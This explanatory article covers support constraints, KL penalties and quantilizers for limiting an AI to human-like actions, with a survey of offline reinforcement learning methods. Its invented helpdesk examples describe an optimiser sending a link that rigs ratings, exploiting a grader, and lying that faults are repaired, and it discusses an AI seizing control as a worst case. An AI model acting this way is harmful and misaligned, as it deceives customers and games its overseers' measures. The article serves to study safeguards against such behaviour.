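# Restricting AI actions to those within the human demonstrator's support

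## What does it mean to limit an AI to actions a human might take?

A support constraint is a rule that limits an AI system to actions a human would take with some probability. That human, called the demonstrator, may be one person or many people together. The AI may choose whichever of these actions scores best, but it may not take any other action, however high its score. Engineers who train robots from old recordings adopted such rules because their programs kept choosing actions on which there was no data. AI safety researchers took up a closely related idea because they worried that a capable system would find strategies nobody had foreseen.

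In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a loop in which the agent takes an action, such as a motor movement or a keystroke, and receives an observation, such as a camera image. The actions and observations so far make up the agent's situation, and its policy gives a probability to each action in each situation. People have policies too, though nobody has written them down. A person who met the same situation many times would usually do one thing and occasionally another.

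Rewards rarely capture everything people want. An AI usually optimises a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for good behaviour, and it can raise the proxy without behaving well. In one test in Carey's *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019), an agent had to drive a simulated car out of a valley to a finish line, and its proxy reward was how far right the car stood. The trained agent parked on the right-hand slope and never went to the finish. Language models have the same weakness. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the reward signal used to tune them "at best a proxy objective" and warns of over-optimisation, which means raising the proxy so far that the behaviour gets worse.

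### Between copying and optimising

One way to avoid such results is to drop the reward and train the AI to copy people. But *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that imitation often cannot surpass the behaviour in the data, which is a problem when the people in the data were not experts. Under a support constraint, the AI tries to do better than the demonstrator while taking only actions the demonstrator might take.

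Suppose a customer complains to a helpdesk that the company charged her twice. The table gives invented figures for how often one helpdesk worker would send each reply, and for the proxy reward, which is customers' rating of the reply out of five.

| Reply | How often the worker sends it | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Apologise and refund the extra charge | 60% | 4.2 |
| Ask for the invoice number | 25% | 3.5 |
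| Send a link to the billing help page | 14% | 2.0 |
| Refund, then phone to check the money arrived | 1% | 4.8 |
| Send a link that files a five-star rating when the customer opens it | 0% | 5.0 |

An AI that copies the worker averages about 3.7. An AI that optimises the rating freely sends the rigged link every time and scores 5.0, at which point the rating measures nothing. Under a support constraint the AI refunds and phones every time, and scores 4.8. The worker does this too, only a hundred times less often. The constraint puts no limit on frequency, so it has nothing to say about whether the company can afford to phone everybody. (A density constraint, the usual alternative, would charge the AI for the hundredfold increase.)

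Some proposals fall between the copy and the support-constrained optimiser. A quantilizer samples at random from the top fraction q of the demonstrator's distribution, ranked by proxy reward. With q at 10%, the helpdesk AI would phone one customer in ten and refund the other nine. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced Jessica Taylor's work on the idea in *New paper* (2015), which describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. Carey notes that a quantilizer reproduces the demonstrator at q = 1 and approaches always picking the highest-ranked action in the demonstrator's support as q shrinks towards zero.

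### What support is

A policy's support in a given situation is the set of actions that the policy gives a probability above zero. In the example, the worker's support contains four replies, and the rigged link is outside it. Support depends on the situation. Refunding a charge is ordinary when the company took the money twice, but it may be outside the worker's support when the customer has never bought anything.

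Nobody can show that a person would never take a certain action, so working definitions use a small probability threshold, ε, instead of zero. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2019) forbids any action whose probability under the demonstrator's policy is at or below ε, and leaves the AI free to set the probabilities of all the others. These remaining actions are the ε-support. A threshold high enough to exclude a person's rare mistakes also excludes their rare good ideas. With ε at 0.5%, for example, the helpdesk AI may still phone customers, but at 2% it may not, and its best remaining reply is the plain refund.

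### The human, the record and the model

People often use "what the human would do" to mean one of three sets of actions, and much of the difficulty of the subject comes from the differences between them.

The demonstrator's support is everything she would do with nonzero probability, including things she has never had occasion to do. Engineers can't observe it directly. They have only a dataset, which is a finite record of what she did. Suppose the worker makes a follow-up phone call in 1% of her replies to double-charge complaints. The call is in her support, but there is a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) that a log of 100 replies contains no such call. Real logs have even fewer examples of each situation, because the exact same situation seldom comes up twice. Some methods still confine the AI to the recorded actions. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement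 Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a sample constraint and distinguishes it from a support constraint. A sample constraint is simpler to enforce, but it is too cautious wherever good actions are rare in the log.

An imitator is a model trained to predict the demonstrator's actions. It generalises from the log, so it can assign probabilities to replies that never appear there, and in practice people often use those probabilities in place of the demonstrator's own. But the imitator may give almost no probability to a reply the demonstrator would send. It may also give noticeable probability to one she would never send. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this happens because a careful predictor in a new situation does not know enough to rule such an action out.

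Support is harder to define usefully for language models because their last step, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities that are never exactly zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that such a model gives some probability to every finite text its generation rules permit, but many correct answers are so improbable that no realistic amount of sampling would produce them. Taken literally, a language model's support includes nearly everything anyone could write, so a support constraint on text is meaningful only with a threshold or some other test.

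### How big is an action, and whose is it?

The word "action" can cover very different amounts of behaviour. For a chatbot, *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats the conversation so far as the situation and a whole reply as the action. An action could also be a single token (the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at one step), a tool call (in which the AI runs a command or changes a record in another program), or, at the largest size, a plan made up of a sequence of steps.

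The effect of the restriction depends on whether it applies to tokens, messages, tool calls or plans. A limit on individual tokens mostly stops the AI from writing strings that no person would write, and it lets a fluent threat through if each word follows naturally from the one before. A limit on whole messages can exclude the threat. A limit on tool calls can exclude a command that no employee would run, such as deleting the customer database in answer to a billing question. Only a limit on plans can exclude a scheme whose every step is routine. For example, a helpdesk worker issues 40-dollar refunds all day, but hardly any worker would open three thousand accounts and refund 40 dollars to each.

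If an action counts as within the human's support whenever its probability is above zero, checking each step and checking the whole plan should give the same result. A plan's probability is the product of its steps' probabilities, each conditional on everything that came before, so if every step has a positive probability, the plan does too. In practice, the two checks can disagree for two reasons. One is the use of a probability threshold, since ten steps that each have a 5% chance make a sequence with a chance of about one in ten trillion. The other is missing context. A rule that judges each refund only by the complaint on the screen can't detect that it is the three-thousandth refund that night.

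Whose actions count matters as much as how large the actions are. A population's support contains whatever any of its members would do, so it is wider than one person's and includes both better and worse actions. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, illustrate the possible benefit. They studied 5,172 customer-service workers at a large software firm as it introduced an AI tool that suggested replies. Workers resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and the less skilled about 30% more, while the best gained a little speed and lost a little quality. Less skilled workers also began to write more like the highly skilled ones, and the economists suggest that the tool may have been spreading the best workers' habits. The study is only an analogy, because workers could ignore the suggestions and nobody imposed a support constraint on the tool, but it fits the idea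 that doing more often what some people already do can bring large gains.

The same pooling also admits the habits of the worst workers. In a workforce of that size, something that one person always does and nobody else ever does has a pooled probability of about 0.02%, and so does something that everybody does once in five thousand times. A threshold on the pooled probability therefore cannot distinguish a lone expert's technique from a lone thief's trick or a rare slip that everyone makes. Pooling can also combine different people's lapses. If one worker is lax about checking identity and another is lax about changing bank details, an AI that checks each step separately against the pool can make both lapses, which neither worker would do. Choosing the demonstrators is therefore a safety decision. Cohen and colleagues require only that people can be trusted to avoid the particular outcomes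 one wants to prevent, not that they are trustworthy in every respect.

### Two reasons for the restriction

The older reason for the limit is that a system has little evidence about actions unlike those in its data. Many systems choose actions with a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward will eventually follow from an action. The estimate is reasonably good where the data contain similar actions. Elsewhere it may be too high or too low, and a system that picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick one whose value is overestimated. The error then spreads, because training uses the estimate for one step as the target for the step before. Kumar and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on recordings of an expert controlling a simulated running robot. The algorithm's value estimates were large and positive while the rewards it actually earned were negative,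 and more recordings did not help. An agent that can act during training could try the overrated action and lower its estimate after a poor reward, but an agent learning from a fixed dataset cannot. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says this is why caution about actions outside the data became the field's dominant design principle.

The other reason is danger, which would remain even if every value estimate were exact. When the proxy reward is slightly wrong, the highest-scoring strategies may be strange ones that exploit the error. In MIRI's example, a system given the goal of reducing cancer rates does so by increasing the rate of some other fatal illness. A person trying to cure cancer would not do that, so a limit on un-humanlike actions excludes it without anyone having to foresee it. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*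 (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) applies this reasoning to the worst case. It argues that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an AI that did so would be a very poor imitation of a human. This argument applies only in part to a support-constrained AI, which optimises as well as imitates and may constantly do things that people do once in a lifetime.

The two reasons for the restriction call for different sets of allowed actions. Reliable value estimates depend on what is in the data, whoever produced it, so the AI should avoid even a harmless action if it is missing from the log, because its value can't be estimated reliably. For safety, the set should contain what the demonstrator would really do, which excludes a harmful action that got into the log by mistake. An AI that can try actions and see the reward has less need of the restriction for its estimates, but it needs it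 just as much for safety, and perhaps more, because it could discover the rigged link by trying things out.

The restriction can also exclude good actions. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played move 37, which Leike and colleagues describe as one "that no human would have recommended" and which turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. A rule that excluded every move a human would not make would have excluded move 37.

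Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on three questions. Which dangerous strategies does it block, and which remain possible through ordinary human actions? How can anyone estimate a person's or a population's support from a finite record, especially when the actions are text? How much useful ability does an AI lose when it may do only what some human might have done?

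## How does a support constraint differ from a density or KL constraint?

A support constraint determines which actions the AI may take, while a density constraint limits how far the probability of each action may move from the human's. As an example with invented figures, suppose a customer reports a fault to a helpdesk and a program scores the reply between 0 and 1. The score is the proxy reward, r, and β is the probability that a human worker sends the reply.

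| | Reply | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send a link to the standard instructions | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Ask what she has tried and suggest a fix | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 3 | Work through the fault with her | 0.0499 | 0.80 |
| 4 | Tell her, falsely, that the fault is repaired | 0.0001 | 0.95 |
| 5 | Send text that makes the program record full marks | 0 | 1.00 |

The fourth reply is a lie that a worker tells once in 10,000 such conversations. It scores well because the program scores the reply before the customer finds out. The fifth is an exploit that no worker would send. The worker's average score is 0.565. An AI with no constraint sends the exploit every time and scores 1.

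### Limits on which actions

Write π(a|s) for the probability that the AI takes action a in situation s. The strict support constraint is then

π(a|s) = 0 whenever β(a|s) = 0.

*PIQL* (2025), a paper on learning from fixed datasets, defines its class of permitted policies in exactly this way. An AI that maximises average reward under this rule puts all its probability on one permitted action. In the example, it scores 0.95 by telling the lie every time, 10,000 times as often as the human does.

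The ε-support version replaces zero with a threshold:

π(a|s) = 0 whenever β(a|s) < ε.

Kumar and colleagues use this set to prove a bound on the errors of a system that learns from recordings. Definitions differ on whether the set includes an action with probability exactly ε, but the difference doesn't matter here. With ε = 0.01, the lie is excluded, and the AI chooses the third reply every time and scores 0.80. Any threshold above 0.0001 and up to 0.0499 gives the same result, while a lower one allows the lie again. Above 0.70, no reply qualifies and the AI has nothing it is allowed to do. This is a real problem when there are so many possible actions that each one is rare.

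The threshold also loosely limits how much more often the policy can take an action than the demonstrator did. A permitted action has β of at least ε, and π cannot exceed 1, so the policy can take it at most 1/ε times as often, or 100 times when ε = 0.01. The strict rule has no such limit.

A support constraint leaves the AI free to choose how often it takes each of the demonstrator's actions. Kumar and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a demonstrator who acts almost at random. An AI that must match her frequencies will also act almost at random, even if the recordings contain enough information to learn a very good policy. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also leaves the frequencies free, using a training objective that penalizes policies outside the support but not those inside it.

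### Limits on how often

The usual measure of a change in frequencies is the KL divergence:

KL(π||β) = Σ π(a|s) · log( π(a|s) / β(a|s) ), summed over the actions.

The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of the ratio of the AI's probability for an action to the human's, weighted by how often the AI takes each action. It is measured in nats. An action that the AI takes twice as often as the human contributes 0.69 nats each time it comes up. One that the AI takes less often than the human contributes a negative amount, though the total is never below zero. Cohen and colleagues describe an observer who sees the actions and doesn't know whether the AI or the human chose them. If the AI chose them, the KL divergence is the average amount of evidence the observer gets for that.

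Under a **KL budget**, the policy π maximises average reward subject to KL(π||β) ≤ B. The budget can cover one decision or many. Cohen and colleagues apply theirs to the whole remaining sequence of actions, under the worst-case observations the AI might receive. The divergence of a sequence is the expected sum of the divergences of its steps, so an allowance of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 1,000-token reply. That is enough for π to always produce something that β produces once in 22,000 attempts.

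A **KL penalty** instead charges a price, λ, for each nat. The AI maximises

Σ π(a|s) · r(a) − λ · KL(π||β).

The solution has a closed form. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another must gain nothing, so r(a) − λ·log(π(a|s)/β(a|s)) must be the same for every action with β above zero. Call that common value V. Rearranging gives

π(a|s) = β(a|s) · exp((r(a) − V)/λ),

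or, more briefly, π proportional to β·exp(r/λ), with V fixed by the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, use the same formula for tasks with many steps, where a learned estimate of the long-run reward, Q, takes the place of r.

In the example, with λ = 0.1, the four values of β·exp(r/λ) are 103.9, 274.2, 148.8 and 1.34. They add up to 528.1, so the AI sends the first reply 19.7% of the time, the second 51.9%, the third 28.2% and the lie 0.25%. V is 0.627, and a reply becomes more common than it was under β exactly when its score is higher than V.

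The multiplier exp((r − V)/λ) depends on an action's reward and not on how rare the action is. The lie becomes 25 times as common because it scores 0.95, and the probability of an honest reply with the same score would be multiplied by the same factor. The result is sensitive to λ. The AI lies 2.3% of the time at λ = 0.05 and 78% of the time at λ = 0.02.

A KL penalty and a KL budget trace out the same set of policies, because any budget tight enough to constrain the AI corresponds to some λ. They behave differently when someone fixes λ or the budget in advance and the rewards turn out larger than expected. If the lie scored 2 instead of 0.95, the AI under λ = 0.1 would tell it 99% of the time, despite a KL divergence of 9 nats. Under a budget equal to its earlier divergence, 0.63 nats, it could not lie more than about 10% of the time at any reward. Cohen and colleagues saw this problem with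 a fixed penalty when training a language model. Once the agent found a sufficiently rewarding strategy, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty large enough to stop it kept the agent from learning anything. They then designed a policy that could not exceed a set budget.

The **quantilizer** limits each action separately. Its cut falls where the highest-scoring actions have a combined probability q under β. Every action entirely above the cut gets probability β/q, everything below it gets zero, and an action that straddles the cut gets whatever is left. It follows that

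π(a|s) ≤ β(a|s)/q,

which Carey states as a lemma. With q = 0.1 the lie rises from 0.01% to 0.1% and the third reply from 4.99% to 49.9%. The second reply straddles the cut and takes the remaining 50%.

The cap limits expected harm even from harms that nobody has listed. Let c(a) be any nonnegative cost. Since no action is more than 1/q times as likely as under the human distribution, the expected cost is at most 1/q times the human's. MIRI gives the example of q = 0.1, where the expected cost is at most ten times that of drawing actions from the human distribution. Any policy with this guarantee must respect the cap on every action, because all the cost could lie on the one action where it doesn't. Among these policies, the quantilizer earns the highest proxy reward because it gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows.

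| Rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (lie) | 5 (exploit) | Average r | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human worker | 70% | 25% | 4.99% | 0.01% | 0 | 0.565 | 0 |
| No constraint | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 | infinite |
| Strict support | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0.95 | 9.2 |
| ε-support, ε = 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 3.0 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 19.7% | 51.9% | 28.2% | 0.25% | 0 | 0.689 | 0.63 |
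| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0 | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.750 | 1.50 |

### How a KL limit contains the support constraint

The exploit gets no probability under the KL penalty, although the penalty has no separate rule against it. If β is zero and π is not, the ratio inside the logarithm is infinite, and so is the divergence. Any policy with a finite KL(π||β) therefore stays inside the demonstrator's support. So when β really is the demonstrator's own policy, a KL limit amounts to the strict support constraint plus a charge for reweighting what is left. The support constraint on its own makes reweighting free. (With a learned imitator in place of β the argument no longer protects anyone, because a policy can be close to the imitator and infinitely far from the human.)

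A KL limit doesn't enforce the ε-support rule, though. It leaves the lie at 0.25%, whereas a threshold of 0.01 removes it. *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same criticism of divergence penalties in general. Support depends on how large β is at each action, and a penalty on the overall distance between two distributions may not match that, so the policy can still take actions that the data hardly cover.

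The order of the two policies inside the brackets also matters. KL(β||π) averages over the human's choices, not the AI's. Suppose the AI copies the worker 99% of the time and sends the exploit the other 1%. Then KL(β||π) is only 0.01 nats, while KL(π||β) is infinite. A limit on KL(β||π) would make the AI keep doing everything the human does, but would hardly restrain it from doing other things.

The two constraints are also the two settings of one dial in Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*. They start from the fact that a KL penalty has two parts. One rewards the AI for keeping its choices varied, and the other rewards it for choosing actions to which the human gives high probability. They let the weight on the second part vary. In the notation used here, the best policy becomes

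π proportional to β^k · exp(r/λ).

At k = 1 this is the KL penalty. At k = 0 the human's frequencies drop out and only the support constraint remains. Above 1 the policy moves towards plain imitation, and it ends up concentrating on whatever the human does most. With λ = 0.1 in the example, the AI lies 76% of the time at k = 0, 9% at k = 0.5, 0.25% at k = 1 and less than 0.0001% at k = 2. (It doesn't lie every time at k = 0 because the reward for variety is still there.)

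At the support end, the formula taken literally would readmit the exploit and give it 56%. This is because any positive number to the power 0 is 1, and the usual convention makes 0 to the power 0 equal to 1 as well. Han and colleagues keep the exploit out by training the policy only on actions in the dataset. They also impose their limit as an average over all the situations in the data, because a separate limit for each would mean an impractical number of limits. The AI could therefore stray a long way from the human in one situation and make up for it by staying close in the others.

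*Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (2022) turns a density constraint into roughly a support constraint. It reweights the demonstrator's distribution, by different amounts in different situations, and then holds the AI close to the reweighted version. The AI gets plenty of freedom where people's behaviour varies widely and little where they nearly all do the same thing.

### One family of measures

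These rules look like separate inventions, but each of them limits some member of a single family, the Rényi divergences. van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, give the divergence of order α between two distributions P and Q, with probabilities p and q, as

D_α(P||Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ p^α · q^(1−α).

(This q is a probability, not the quantilizer's fraction.) The Rényi divergences of orders 0, 1 and infinity are defined as limits. Order 1 is the KL divergence. Order infinity is the logarithm of the largest ratio p/q anywhere, so the quantilizer's cap means that D_∞(π||β) is at most ln(1/q), where q is now the quantilizer's fraction. For q = 0.1, that is 2.3 nats. Order 2 is a function of the chi-squared distance. The divergence never falls as the order rises, so a bound of a given size at a high order is at least as strict as the same bound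 at a lower one.

A support constraint corresponds to the Rényi divergence of order 0, but with the two policies swapped. D_0(β||π) is −ln of the probability that π gives to actions in β's support, so it is zero exactly when the AI never leaves that support. The unswapped version, D_0(π||β), measures how much of the human's behaviour lies within the AI's range. It would be zero even for an AI that did everything the human does and also sent the exploit.

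The family also makes it clear why the KL divergence contains the support constraint and lower orders don't. For orders between 0 and 1, van Erven and Harremoës give the identity

D_α(π||β) = α/(1 − α) · D_(1−α)(β||π).

For the AI that copies the worker 99% of the time and sends the exploit 1% of the time, the right-hand divergence at every order α below 1 is 0.01 nats multiplied by a factor that depends only on α. The factor is 1 at order 0.5, so the divergence there is 0.01 nats. It rises to about 1 nat at order 0.99 and 10 nats at order 0.999, and is infinite at order 1. Order 1 is therefore the lowest order at which any finite limit on the divergence prevents the AI from ever leaving the support, rather than only limiting how often it does.

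The order of the Rényi divergence can change which of two policies is further from the human. In the example, the quantilizer is further away than the KL-penalised policy by KL divergence (1.50 nats against 0.63) but closer by the largest probability ratio (10 against 25). Van Erven and Harremoës show that the order makes no difference when a distribution is restricted to a subset of its outcomes and the proportions within the subset are kept. The divergence from the original is then −ln of the subset's original probability. Always telling the lie is a restriction to one outcome of probability 0.0001, so its divergence from the human is 9.2 nats at every order.

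### Why total variation distance is a poor substitute

Total variation distance is a simpler way to compare two policies, but it works badly as a density constraint. It is the share of probability, from 0 to 1, that has to move to turn one policy into the other.

Suppose the AI may move at most 10 percentage points of probability between replies. It takes them from the lowest-scoring reply and gives them all to the highest-scoring one. The link to the instructions falls from 70% to 60%, and the exploit rises from 0% to 10%. If the AI must also stay within the human's support, it can't use the exploit, so the 10 points go to the lie, which becomes about a thousand times as common as before.

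Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, the optimal policy raises the probability only of actions that maximise the reward. If any other action had gained probability, moving a little of that probability to the best action would increase the reward without increasing the distance from the reference, so the policy would not have been optimal. The theorem doesn't depend on how good the reference policy β is, so it holds even when β perfectly copies a trustworthy person. If the worry is that reward-maximising actions are harmful, a limit under which only those actions gain probability is the wrong kind.

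A KL penalty behaves differently because the penalty for adding probability to an action rises as that action's probability grows relative to β. Eventually, adding probability to the second-best action improves the objective more, so the increases are spread across actions. In the example, the KL-penalised policy is 50 percentage points from the worker's policy in total variation, five times the limit just considered, and it tells a lie in one conversation in 400.

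### What each constraint protects against

A support constraint blocks any action the human demonstrator would never take, such as an exploit, however high it scores. It does not block harmful actions the demonstrator takes rarely, such as lying. Suppose a worker lies in one of every 10,000 conversations, and each lie does 100 units of harm. The worker causes 0.01 units of harm per conversation on average, while an AI that lies in every conversation causes 100 and still satisfies the strict support constraint.

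A density constraint limits how much more common the AI can make a rare action. On the same figures, the KL-penalised AI causes 0.25 units of harm per conversation and the quantilizer causes 0.1. The ε-support rule causes none, but only because the lie happened to fall below the threshold. If the worker had told the lie 2% of the time, it would have been above the threshold, and the AI would have told it in every conversation.

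A cap on the density ratio works much better than a KL limit for actions that must stay rare. Suppose the human does something harmful once in 10,000 times, and the AI's KL divergence from the human is limited to 1 nat. Group the possible actions into "the harmful one" and "all the others". Grouping never increases the divergence, as van Erven and Harremoës show, so the divergence on this two-way choice is also at most 1 nat. The AI can then take the harmful action with a probability of at most about 15.5%, whatever the reward. If the human does it only once in a million times, this ceiling falls to about 9.5%. The human rate has dropped a hundredfold but the ceiling has dropped by less than half, because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 caps the ratio itself at 10, so its ceiling falls a hundredfold too, from 0.1% to 0.001%.

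The quantilizer's cap has weaknesses too. If it applies separately to each step of a plan, the factors multiply, so three steps at q = 0.1 can make a sequence 1,000 times as likely as it was. MIRI says that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The cap also limits only how much more likely an action can become, not how much less likely. In the example, the quantilizer never sends the link to the standard instructions, which the worker sends 70% of the time, so any benefit of that reply that the score misses is lost. Carey finds that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the value that the proxy misses has an upper limit, meaning the proxy can miss great harm but not unlimited benefit. If the missing value can be unlimited in both directions, only copying the demonstrator exactly has any guarantee.

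Carey shows that once a policy gives any probability to an action outside the demonstrator's support, its worst-case loss has no limit, because the demonstrations contain no information about how bad that action is. If the worker causes a harm occasionally, however, its frequency can be measured from the worker's conversations, and the quantilizer can raise that frequency up to tenfold.

Whether to penalize reweighting also depends on whether the demonstrator's rarest actions are mistakes or good ideas. If the fourth reply were an unusually good diagnosis, with the same β and the same score, the strict support constraint would be the best rule in the table, because customers would get the diagnosis every time instead of once in 400 conversations, as they would under the KL penalty.

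## What has offline reinforcement learning shown about support constraints?

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed record of past behaviour, with no new trials. Researchers use it where trials are expensive or dangerous, as in driving and medicine. Each entry in the record contains a situation, the demonstrator's action, the resulting reward and the next situation. Most of the experimental evidence on support constraints in control tasks comes from this field, but the experiments had a narrower aim than AI safety. They test whether staying within the support keeps value estimates reliable and earns more reward. The demonstrator is usually another program, often one whose training stopped halfway, and the reward usually measures what the researchers want accurately.

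### How unseen actions corrupt value estimates

Many of these methods learn a value function, written Q(s, a) for action a in situation s. Training moves Q(s, a) towards a target:

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over all actions a′.

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count less. The record contains s, a, r and s′, but not a′, because the maximum is taken over every action possible in s′, including those the demonstrator never took. Q also gives values for those actions, but the training data never correct them.

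Suppose, with invented figures, that s′ offers ten actions, each truly worth 5 points, and the record contains only two of them. The estimates for those two are close to 5. The estimates for the other eight are guesses, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 3 points. Although the guesses are unbiased, the highest of them will be about 4.3 points too high on average. The training target for the earlier action a uses this maximum, so it is also about 4.3 points too high. The error has now spread to an action that is in the record, and in the next round it moves back another step.

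Kumar and colleagues derived an upper limit on this growth. The error in an estimate is at most the current round's fitting error plus γ times the previous round's largest error among the next situation's actions. If every round adds 1 point of fitting error and γ is 0.99, the total can approach 100 points.

Their experiments support this account. An ordinary algorithm with no constraint often did well on recordings of random behaviour, which contain every kind of action, so no action is unfamiliar. It failed on recordings of near-optimal behaviour because they contain no mistakes, and the algorithm cannot learn from them that mistakes are bad.

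### What a wider set of actions costs

The obvious remedy is to take the maximum over fewer actions. Kumar and colleagues work out what this gains and loses. Let Π be the set of policies that training may consider. Once training has settled, the average gap between the learned policy's value and the best possible value is at most

γ/(1−γ)² · [ C(Π) · δ + ((1−γ)/γ) · α(Π) ].

The **suboptimality** term, α(Π), measures how much value is lost because the best policy may lie outside Π. The **concentrability** term, C(Π), measures how far the policies in Π can take the agent from the situations in the data. It equals 1 if Π contains only the policy that produced the data, and it can be infinite if Π allows actions outside the support. It multiplies δ, the fitting error on actions the allowed policies might take. Widening Π lowers α(Π) and raises C(Π).

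The support constraint controls both terms with one number, the threshold ε. If Π contains every policy that avoids actions with β below ε, then

C(Π) ≤ C(β) · [ 1 + γ(1−ε) / ((1−γ) · f(ε)) ],

where f(ε) is how often the data visit the rarest situation that these policies can reach. Raising ε puts some of the rare situations out of reach, so f(ε) goes up and the bound on C comes down. But a higher ε may also exclude the best action, which raises α.

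The bound is useful for predicting the direction of these effects but not their size. If γ is 0.99, ε is 0.1 and the rarest situation makes up 1% of the data, the term in brackets is about 8,900, which would allow almost any error.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a small grid. The agent starts in the top-left corner and has to reach the bottom-left, but the demonstrator usually walks to the bottom-right, with a little random wandering. With no constraint, large errors spread from the rarely visited squares into the well-visited ones. When training may consider only the demonstrator's own policy, the errors stay small, but that policy goes to the wrong corner. With a well-chosen set of policies between these extremes, the errors stay in the rarely visited squares and the agent loses little of the best policy's value.

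### How the methods find the support

Nobody has direct access to the demonstrator's policy β, so each method needs a way to tell which actions are in the support. Mao and colleagues sort support methods into two groups. Some learn to generate actions like the demonstrator's and choose the best one generated. Others estimate how probable each action was under β and constrain the learned policy to the probable ones.

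**BCQ** (batch-constrained Q-learning, 2018) belongs to the first group. *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes BCQ as training a generative model on the recorded data, drawing many candidate actions from it, adjusting each one slightly, and taking the candidate with the highest estimated value. Kumar and colleagues found that BCQ did well on expert data but often performed about the same as plain imitation, and that it did poorly on random data, where imitation is of little use.

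Kumar and colleagues' own replacement, **BEAR** (2019), compares a few actions drawn from the agent with a few from the record, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD is the average similarity within each sample, added together, minus twice the average similarity between the samples. With many samples, it compares how often the two policies take each action. In simulations, Kumar and colleagues found that with only a handful of samples, MMD has nearly the same value as it would if the demonstrator had used every action in her support equally often. It therefore behaves roughly like a support test, though no theorem guarantees this. Four samples worked slightly better than ten.

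**SPOT** (2022) estimates the density of each action directly. (Robot actions are continuous, so β is a density here.) It trains a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative network that also gives a lower bound on the log-density of any action. Its starting point is a rule that log β must exceed a threshold in every situation. SPOT requires this only on average over situations, and then converts it into a penalty. The agent ends up maximising

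Q(s, a) + λ · log β̂(a|s).

This formula no longer has a threshold, so if two actions are both comfortably within the support and one is ten times as common as the other, the more common one gets a bonus of 2.3λ. SPOT therefore still acts partly as a density constraint.

*Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, from March 2025, removes that bonus. Its method, OSC, applies only a flat penalty for leaving the support. The difference shows in a small grid task where the demonstrator chooses the right move less and less often as she nears the goal. An agent with a KL penalty copies this decline, and SPOT breaks down where the right move becomes rare. With a flat penalty, however, a small error in the density estimate near the threshold can switch the whole penalty on or off. OSC uses a diffusion model, which estimates densities more accurately than a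 VAE. Replacing it with a VAE gave poor results in many environments.

The VAE tends to spread probability across the space between distinct habits. In *Constrained Policy Optimization with Explicit Behavior Density for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) blame this for poor density estimates and train a Flow-GAN, a different generative network, instead. They also want the permitted region to include actions that the demonstrator could have taken but that are missing from the record.

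**Implicit Q-learning** (IQL, 2021) never evaluates an unrecorded action, so it doesn't have to determine which actions are within the demonstrator's support. It replaces the maximum over action values with an expectile, a kind of average in which results above the estimate count for more than results below it. If two recorded actions are equally common and worth 0 and 10, their ordinary average is 5, but an expectile that gives nine times the weight to the higher side is 9. The agent then imitates the recorded actions, with more weight on the better ones. This step acts as an implicit KL constraint, so the policy still partly reflects how often the demonstrator took each action.

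*Supported Trust Region Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces **STR**, a method that gradually removes the influence of how often the demonstrator took each action. STR makes a series of small updates, each limited in its KL divergence from the agent's current policy, whereas earlier methods measured from the demonstrator's policy. Each update multiplies an action's probability by a positive number, so an action with probability zero stays at zero, and every other action can rise as far as its value justifies. Even if each step could only double the odds of an action, one that the demonstrator took 1% of the time would pass 50% after seven steps. STR trains only on recorded actions, weighted by π/β̂, the ratio of the agent's policy to the estimated demonstrator policy. This pulls the agent back if errors carry it outside the support.

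If the value estimates are exact, STR improves at every step until it reaches the best policy within the support. The equivalent guarantee for earlier density methods is only that they don't get worse. The same paper proves that a KL budget of ε nats in every situation caps the improvement over the demonstrator in proportion to √ε. But at γ = 0.99 this cap is lower than the highest possible value only for budgets under about 0.0002 nats, so it is of little use for the budgets people choose in practice.

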